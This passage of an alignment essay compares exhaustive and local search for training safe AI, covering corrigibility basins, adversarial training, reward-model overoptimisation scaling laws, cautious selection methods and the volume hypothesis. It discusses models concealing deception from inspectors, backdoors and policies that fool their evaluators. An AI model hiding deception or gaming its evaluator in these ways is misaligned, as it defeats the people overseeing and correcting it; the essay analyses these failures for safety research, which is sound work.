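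Eight votes on each of four requirements would take 32 runs per answer, about as many as in the estimate above. Dash and colleagues judge every answer, so the overhead of their procedure is closer to 22 than to 2.2.

Dai's objection is therefore serious, but designers can answer it if they have enough verdicts they trust for other reasons. In Christiano's scheme, the human judge provides these verdicts. Trusted verdicts will be hardest to get for the most advanced questions, where the judge relies most on the model's help.

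Using a model to grade itself is already common in research. *Trust but Verify!* (2025), a survey of methods for checking models' answers, covers models trained to evaluate their own outputs. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trains one shared model both to write research reports and to choose the criteria for grading them. Training rewards the grader when its criteria make the writer's behaviour more stable and reproducible, which doesn't ensure that the criteria are right. This research aims to improve answers and doesn't test whether a model can help people keep control of its more capable successor.

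### Subtasks that keep changing

Even an undamaged judge can become outdated. Christiano warned that the questions a judge must answer change during training. Early on, the judge might need to check whether a sum is right, and a year later whether a plan depends on misleading the auditors. A model that has learned to answer the first kind of question may be poor at the second.

Judges in existing systems have a similar weakness. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared language models as judges of creative writing. At every size studied, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of examples than those that didn't. When the judges supplied the reward during training, this ranking often reversed, because the output of the model being trained had moved away from the examples. So designers can't test a judge once and rely on it for the rest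 of training.

Drawing half the practice questions from recent judging helps with this, since the practice then changes along with the work. In Dash and colleagues' experiments, adding the model's recent answers to the judge's training raised the score from 75.6% to 76.3%. The gain was small, and the task's requirements stayed much the same throughout. A sudden jump in ability would be harder to handle, because the judge would face new questions before it had been trained on them.

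### Trust that carries over

Because local search moves in small steps, designers can also begin with a model weak enough for people to check thoroughly. If each trustworthy model can help people verify that the next one is trustworthy, the final model will be trustworthy too. By contrast, Opt's first answer may already be far beyond what its users can check.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one version of this. A model learns to imitate a human who has copies of that model as assistants. Whenever the designers update the version used as an assistant, the team of human and assistants inspects the model for deception and other catastrophic behaviour. The inspectors are always at least as strong as any team the model has learned to imitate. But the model could still become more capable than they are, for example by finding a more efficient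 way to do what the team does. Deception might also be easier to hide than to detect, so even a stronger inspector could miss it. Hubinger therefore thinks inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, before the model starts to conceal it.

Small errors that no inspector notices can still add up. Suppose each step moves the model 0.001 units away from what its users want. After a million steps, it could be 1,000 units away. If each step also removes 1% of the existing distance, that distance never exceeds 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1 units. The safety of a long training run could depend on whether something corrects the errors in this way.

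In 2017 Christiano argued that a corrigible AI tends to help correct small flaws in its own preferences, an argument Wei Dai quotes in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. He used "corrigible" broadly, for an AI that helps its users find and fix its mistakes and stay in control. An agent will generally prefer to build other agents that share its preferences, so if it has picked up a distorted version of its user's preferences, it will pass on the distortion. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the user's preferences, even if it doesn't fully share them itself, so it has reason to help remove the distortion. Christiano compared corrigibility to a broad basin of attraction, in which a ball rolls back towards the bottom after a small push.

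But the training algorithm, not the model in training, builds the successor, and the model helps to judge answers. For the argument to apply, the model has to recognise answers that would make its successor less corrigible, and the judge has to mark them down. Critics have objected that nobody can reliably measure the motive behind an answer, so the score may not reflect corrigibility. The model may also influence its own updates through its behaviour.

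Another objection is that a basin can be broad in most directions and very narrow in a few. With millions of weights, a small change in any of many directions might make the model stop accepting correction. Christiano conceded that such changes undoubtedly exist, but hoped that designers could set up training to make them unlikely. In support of this, training tends to move the weights in relatively few directions, so it may never move them in most of the dangerous ones.

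There is little evidence either way. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that essentially no empirical work has tested his version of the idea.

### Training an adversary alongside the policy

Finding the policy with the best worst case requires a nested search, which a single call to Opt can't do. Local search can approximate it. The designers train a policy together with an adversary, a second model that searches for inputs on which the policy behaves badly. They alternate between updating the two, without having to fully optimise either before updating the other. If the adversary is as large as the policy and takes as many steps, it roughly doubles the compute, not counting the compute used for judging.

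In another proposal in Hubinger's survey, the team of a human and copies of the model estimates how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. Training then both lowers this estimate and improves the model's imitation of the team, so the check is part of every update instead of happening only at intervals. One risk is that the model might learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer.

Engineers already use alternating updates for other purposes. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) alternates one update of a language model with a few updates of a critic, which learns from the model's latest outputs to predict the reward. An adversary, unlike this critic, is trained to make the model fail, so the updates may never converge.

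A simple game shows why. The policy chooses a number x to minimise x × y, while the adversary chooses y to maximise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither can do better by changing its own number alone. If they take turns making small gradient steps from anywhere else, they circle this point without getting closer. If they step at the same time, they spiral away from it. Designers can often prevent this by changing the update rule, but a rule that works in simple games may not work for a policy and an adversary with billions of weights.

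### Retraining a capable model

All these defences assume that oversight accompanies the model throughout its training. Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that developers could afford this in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), where "prosaic" refers to methods like those already in use. He conjectured that the best AI will come from combining the best algorithms with the best objectives and training environments. This leaves two options:

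- Developers can train a model from scratch on whatever their safety method requires, such as winning debates. They then miss out on the best objectives and environments, and the model falls behind its rivals.
- They can train the most capable model possible and retrain it to win debates afterwards. By then it may have goals of its own, and the retraining may only teach it to look aligned.

In the comments on the *Dilemma*, Christiano replied that he would train for both purposes at once. At every point in training there would be an agent and a question-answerer that knows everything the agent knows, and each update would improve both. He saw a further problem with retraining, because a question-answerer added at the end couldn't learn from the patterns in the main task, so it would know less than the agent and couldn't judge it well.

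Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, would have been nearly as good if it had also learned to answer questions during training. Christiano split this into two questions. The first is whether a policy that plays StarCraft and answers questions would need to be only slightly larger than one that just plays. He thought this reasonably likely, because the answers only have to cover what the model already knows. The second is whether joint training can find such a policy in only slightly more time, and he thought it probably could.

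Kokotajlo remained more sceptical, doubting that adding tasks from a completely different domain to AlphaStar's training would work. Another commenter agreed that this would probably go badly, though he guessed that training would take less than ten times as long. But answering questions about StarCraft draws on many of the same concepts as playing it, and practice at related tasks can even improve a model.

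In a later comment, Kokotajlo wrote that his worry had turned out to be mostly unfounded for language models trained only to predict text, because they probably weren't agents and didn't understand their own situation. This is good news for developers who add oversight at that stage, but it is less relevant to those who first train a model to pursue rewards over long tasks and only then try to align it, which is closer to the case he originally described.

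### Many small searches

Christiano doubted that local search would be easier to align than brute force, since each step is itself a small search. Whether the long sequence of steps makes alignment easier depends on what happens after a bad step.

Breaking a large search into small ones doesn't by itself remove the danger. Suppose each step compares 1,024 small changes to the model, and one possible change in a million is harmful but looks better to the judge than any harmless one. A single step then has about a 0.1% chance of choosing a harmful change, but over a million steps this happens about a thousand times.

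Making updates in sequence helps if later updates undo the damage from a bad one. After a bad update, the model that assists the judge is slightly worse. If it can still detect the new flaw, the next updates will probably correct it. If the flaw also affects its judgement, the flaw may survive and make the next one harder to notice. The answer to Christiano's doubt depends on whether corrigibility has a basin of attraction and whether the human judge has enough independent evidence to notice when the model leaves it.

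### A weaker tool and a weaker rival

The aligned agent also has a weaker unaligned AI to match, because local search is a weaker tool than Opt for building one. Suppose a search for the best settings of the factory machine flips one of the 40 switches at a time and stops when no single flip raises the output. It checks only 40 neighbouring settings in each step, but it may stop at a mediocre setting.

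The complexity class PLS, short for polynomial local search, contains problems of this kind. A fast program can check whether a candidate has a better neighbour, and any candidate without one counts as a solution. A solution always exists, because nothing is better than the best candidate. By a standard theorem, problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check can't be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. So PLS problems are probably not NP-hard, whereas Opt can solve NP-hard problems in one call.

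Gradient descent adjusts continuous weights instead of flipping switches. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding a point where gradient descent stops within a bounded region is as hard as any problem in both PLS and another class, PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, one is given the start of a path through an enormous network and must find another endpoint. The theorem holds even for functions of two variables on a square. It is strong evidence that no fast method can find a stopping point in every case.

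The difficulty arises only at extreme precision. For a function whose values lie between 0 and 1 and whose slope changes at a rate of at most 1, a standard estimate is that gradient descent needs at most about

2 / ε² steps

to reach a point where the slope is below ε. For an ε of 0.01, this is 20,000 steps, whereas for an ε of 2^−40 it is about 2.4 × 10^24. But a flat point need not be a good one. Fearnley and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no fast method can always find even a local minimum, meaning a point with no lower point nearby, unless P = NP.

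When the objective gives 1 to a single secret string and 0 to all others, Opt finds the string in one call, but a local search almost always stops where it started because no neighbour scores higher. If the most profitable policy is hidden like this, a benchmark built with local search will almost never find it, so the aligned agent doesn't have to match it. The designers also lose the complete search for flaws that Opt provides. For example, an adversary trained by gradient descent would almost certainly fail to find the digital signature that triggers a backdoor.

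Training against an adversary may also be harder than training the benchmark. Fearnley and colleagues call problems with two opposing sides conceptually more complex than ordinary minimisation. They cite a proof that such problems are hard to solve even to modest precision, whereas gradient descent on a single objective reaches that precision quickly. These are worst-case results about arbitrary functions, so the difference may be much smaller for the networks engineers train. But the benchmark needs only single-objective search, so developers can't assume that adding an adversary will only double their compute.

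## Do exhaustive and local search find different things?

Local search often misses the best solution, which could make it safer. If an objective contains mistakes, exhaustive search will find whatever exploits them, while local search, which moves in small steps, might stop at an ordinary solution. When many programs get a perfect score, local search might also find a better-behaved one than exhaustive search would.

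### Plans that fool the evaluator

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against building agents that consider every possible plan and carry out the one with the highest rating. One of his examples is an agent that should produce diamonds. A team of enhanced humans rates each plan by spending 5,000 years working out how many diamonds it would yield. One of the possible plans is a long sequence of commands that would impair the whole team and make them write down an enormous number. No plan that the team evaluates properly can get a higher rating, so the agent picks the sequence that fools its evaluators.

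How much harm this does depends on the errors in the ratings. Suppose each rating is the plan's true value plus an independent error, both follow bell curves around zero, and the errors are half as spread out as the true values. On average, the true value of the highest-rated plan is then 80% of its rating, and a larger search still finds a better plan. But suppose instead that one plan in a billion fools the evaluator completely and is rated above every plan that doesn't. An agent that compares 1,000 random plans has a one-in-a-million chance of finding such a plan, while an agent that searches through 2^40 plans finds about 1,100 of them and carries one out.

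Turner thinks real planning works differently. He usually considers at most three plans, and most of the work goes into deciding what to think about next. An agent that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid thoughts that would mislead it, because being misled would leave it with fewer diamonds, while an agent that wants high ratings has a reason to look for them. Turner was about 95% confident that people won't train an evaluator that can withstand agents as intelligent as the one it evaluates.

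This argument is about how an agent chooses plans, not how developers train it. Turner doesn't object to using ratings as rewards in training, since the trained model may end up wanting something other than high ratings. But the problem reappears if the designers use Opt to search for the policy with the highest rating. If some policy can fool the evaluator into giving it the top score, Opt will return one that does, however little that policy optimises when making its own plans.

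One commenter objected that someone who plans in small steps still picks the best of the options they consider, and may find one that fools them. People fall for scams and cults, and some invent crazy ideologies on their own. An AI as competent as a society might have to search as much as that society does, and could come across just as many dangerous ideas. Turner accepted that such ideas might be more common than he had assumed, but expected an agent that tries to avoid them to find far fewer than one that looks for them.

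The commenter also worried that an agent that doesn't maximise would lose to one that does in a fair contest, which is the competitiveness problem that the toy problem raises. Turner replied that maximising wastes computation, because the agent has to defend its evaluator against its own search. This argument is plausible for ordinary decisions, where most options aren't worth considering, but less convincing when the best plan is so unusual that only a very large search would find it.

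### When the score rises and the quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a search optimises an imperfect score too far. The scores came from reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of the human so that they could measure the true quality of every answer. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

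They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling is a small brute-force search in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Reinforcement learning is a local search in which the proxy's scores change the language model's weights in many small steps.

To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the KL divergence. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n sampling it is

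log n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If d is the square root of the divergence, these formulas describe the change in the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that improvement. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Best-of-n falls back to its starting score at twice the distance at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n would do best with about 150 candidates, and with 24 million its pick would be no better than a single random answer.

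Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the scores well when they tested it on up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. This doesn't mean reinforcement learning is safer, because a model can also change in ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but later reached a higher gold score than best-of-n did at any point. So in this experiment, small steps gave no clear protection against errors in the objective.

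*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits *direct alignment algorithms*, which train a language model directly on preferences between answers, without a separate reward model. In predicting how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence.

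But neither method comes close to an exhaustive search. Picking the best of 60,000 candidates gives a divergence of 10 nats from the original model, whereas picking the best of 2^100 would give about 68. Nobody knows whether the curves continue that far. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching very locally around the original model.

### What goes wrong at the top

The gold score fell, which would not have happened if the proxy's score were just the gold score plus bell-shaped noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

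Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. Using a larger language model did not make overoptimisation worse, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues thought these models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a capable policy with a hidden goal. It also leaves out people's own mistakes, because the gold model is right by definition.

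Local search does have the advantage that designers can renew the objective along the way. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if they collected fresh labels and trained a new proxy k times during reinforcement learning. If α and β stayed the same and the distances added up, the final gold score would rise by

β × d × log k.

Based on the fitted curve, using ten proxies instead of one would add about 2.3 × β × d. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many proxies. It gives some quantitative support for updating oversight as the model changes.

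### How much search the data can support

Designers can also collect more data before they optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much additional search this allows. In their model, the true scores of all possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons between answers and a divergence of at most K, no method can raise the expected true score by more than

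σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the comparisons provide no reliable information to guide further search. For best-of-n, K is about log n, so the number of candidates should grow only in proportion to the number of comparisons. A search over 2^100 strings would need about 2^99 comparisons to justify its full divergence, even if every answer suited the prompt. These limits are pessimistic because in the model a comparison reveals nothing about any other answer, whereas real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones.

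Aouad and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached rose linearly with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but a linear fit to log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

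The same pattern appeared with a second method, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty on divergence. But this method only changed how often each of the same 8,192 answers was chosen. It didn't train a model step by step, so it can't show where a real local search would end up.

### Searching less greedily

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) looked for a better way to use the candidates than best-of-n. They proved that the loss from overoptimisation in best-of-n can grow as fast as √n × ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of candidates and ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error on the original model's answers. Scores range from 0 to 1, so if ε is 0.01, the loss can span the whole range at about 10,000 candidates.

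For example, a proxy has an error of 0.01 if it scores 9,999 of every 10,000 answers correctly and gives a perfect score to the other one, which is worthless. The worthless answer turns up about 1% of the time with 100 candidates and 63% of the time with 10,000.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't automatically pick the winner:

1. The original model writes a set of answers, and the proxy scores them.
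2. The procedure calculates a threshold from these scores and a setting that controls how cautious it is.
3. It goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. It returns the first answer it accepts.

For a fixed setting, drawing more candidates makes the procedure follow its intended probabilities more closely, but doesn't push the choice towards ever more extreme scores.

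The cautious procedure takes somewhat more compute than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs 1/ε candidates, while best-of-n needs ε^(−2/3). For an ε of 0.01, that is 100 candidates instead of 22, or about 4.6 times as much compute if producing and scoring answers uses all of it. The guaranteed upper bound on the loss falls from about 0.046 to 0.01. No method that only draws and scores answers can guarantee a loss this small with substantially fewer candidates.

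Huang and colleagues compared the methods on school mathematics problems, using up to 8,192 candidates and the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model without selection.

| Parameters of the reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
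| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The cautious procedure clearly helped with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the stronger ones. Across all the tasks tested, many of the differences were not statistically significant. The figures for the cautious procedure also use the best setting for each case, which designers might not know in advance.

This method fails to solve the toy problem for a more basic reason. Its guarantee is relative to a policy whose answers the original model already gives reasonably often. The bound on the loss grows with √C, where C measures how much more likely those answers are under the comparison policy than under the original model. If the original model would produce the most profitable plan once in 2^100 attempts, C is 2^100 and the guarantee is useless.

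A simpler correction, called quantilisation, has the same weakness. An agent picks at random from, say, the top 0.1% of the plans a person might try. Any plan, disastrous or brilliant, is then at most 1,000 times as likely as it would be if the person chose. The unaligned benchmark has no such limit, and it is powerful because it finds plans that nobody would have found by chance.

### Guessing the weights

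Several programs can score equally well even on a perfect objective. For example, a large neural network can fit its training data with a vast number of different settings of its weights, but only some of these settings do well on new data. Many researchers think gradient descent tends to find the good ones. According to the volume hypothesis, though, almost any search method would find a good one, because good settings take up much more of the space of possible weights than the others that fit the training data.

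Researchers can test this by drawing random weights until a network makes no mistakes on the training data, then measuring its accuracy on new data. Chiang and colleagues did this in 2023, calling the method Guess and Check, and argued that no special bias of gradient descent is needed to explain why networks generalise. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) uses the same method to separate the effects of training from those of the network's design.

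Guess and Check corresponds to an exhaustive search that chooses at random among the programs with a perfect score. Guessing quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. A function that answers yes or no at random gets all of 30 training examples right about once in a billion attempts, and all of 100 about once in 10^30. Random networks can do better because many of them compute simple functions, but these experiments still have to use small training sets.

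The counting argument about the program that tells dogs from cats also supports the volume hypothesis. Suppose one random network in a billion fits 1,000 examples. A network that is wrong on 5% of all inputs gets all 1,000 right with probability 0.95^1000, or about one in 2 × 10^22. So nearly all the networks that fit must have an error below 5%, even though fitting the data was the only criterion for selecting them.

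*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves that guessed networks generalise if a narrow network could have produced the labels. A large network can contain a small one in exponentially many ways, with the remaining weights set so that they don't affect the output. If a small network fits the data, a surprisingly large share of large networks therefore compute the same function and fit it too.

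Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended this argument to weights that can take any value within a range. Suppose a network with width w and depth d explains the data, and someone guesses networks with width W and depth D. With n examples, the error rate of a random network that fits is, with high probability, at most on the order of

w × d × W × D / n,

ignoring logarithms. For a small network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep inside one that is 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. The guarantee survives some wrong labels, but they are expensive. If one label in 10,000 is wrong, the bound for this network rises by 0.3, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

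### Where guessing and training differ

Other results favour gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studied matrix factorisation, which theorists often use as a simplified substitute for real networks. It proves that guessed solutions generalise worse as the network gets wider, until gradient descent does better. However, they generalise better as the network gets deeper. Madhow and Wang's bound weakens with both width and depth, which is consistent with these results because the bound is only an upper limit on the error.

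The experiments also seemed to conflict. In some, guessed networks generalised poorly. Others estimated the relevant volumes with methods from molecular physics and supported the volume hypothesis. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) points out that the two sets of experiments used very different amounts of training data. It studies the range in between with binary networks, using a sampling method that estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient learning did better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the amount of training data grew.

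This suggests that with enough data, how a search chooses among perfect programs may matter less for ordinary accuracy. It is unclear whether this holds for large language models. Madhow and Wang say that it isn't feasible to run their random learner, and language models don't normally fit all their training text exactly, so there is no set of perfect networks to choose from.

Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that two searches find the same programs. Two networks that are each right on 95% of test inputs can disagree on up to 10% of them, and they can differ far more on inputs unlike those in the test.

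Accuracy is almost useless as evidence about hidden goals. A network that misbehaves on only one input in ten million will almost certainly fit 1,000 random examples, so the argument that rules out networks with a 5% error rate doesn't rule out this one. The chance that an exhaustive search returns such a network depends on how many of them there are. For gradient descent, it depends on whether small improvements lead to one. None of these experiments measured either factor.

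Researchers could test this on a small scale with the task in which all the doors are red. They could collect thousands of guessed networks that always reach the door, train thousands more with gradient descent, and put each in a room with a blue door and a red chair. If far fewer of the trained networks than of the guessed ones went to the chair, this would be direct evidence that local search favours the intended goal, at least in small networks. It wouldn't show what happens with a network that can recognise that it is in a test.
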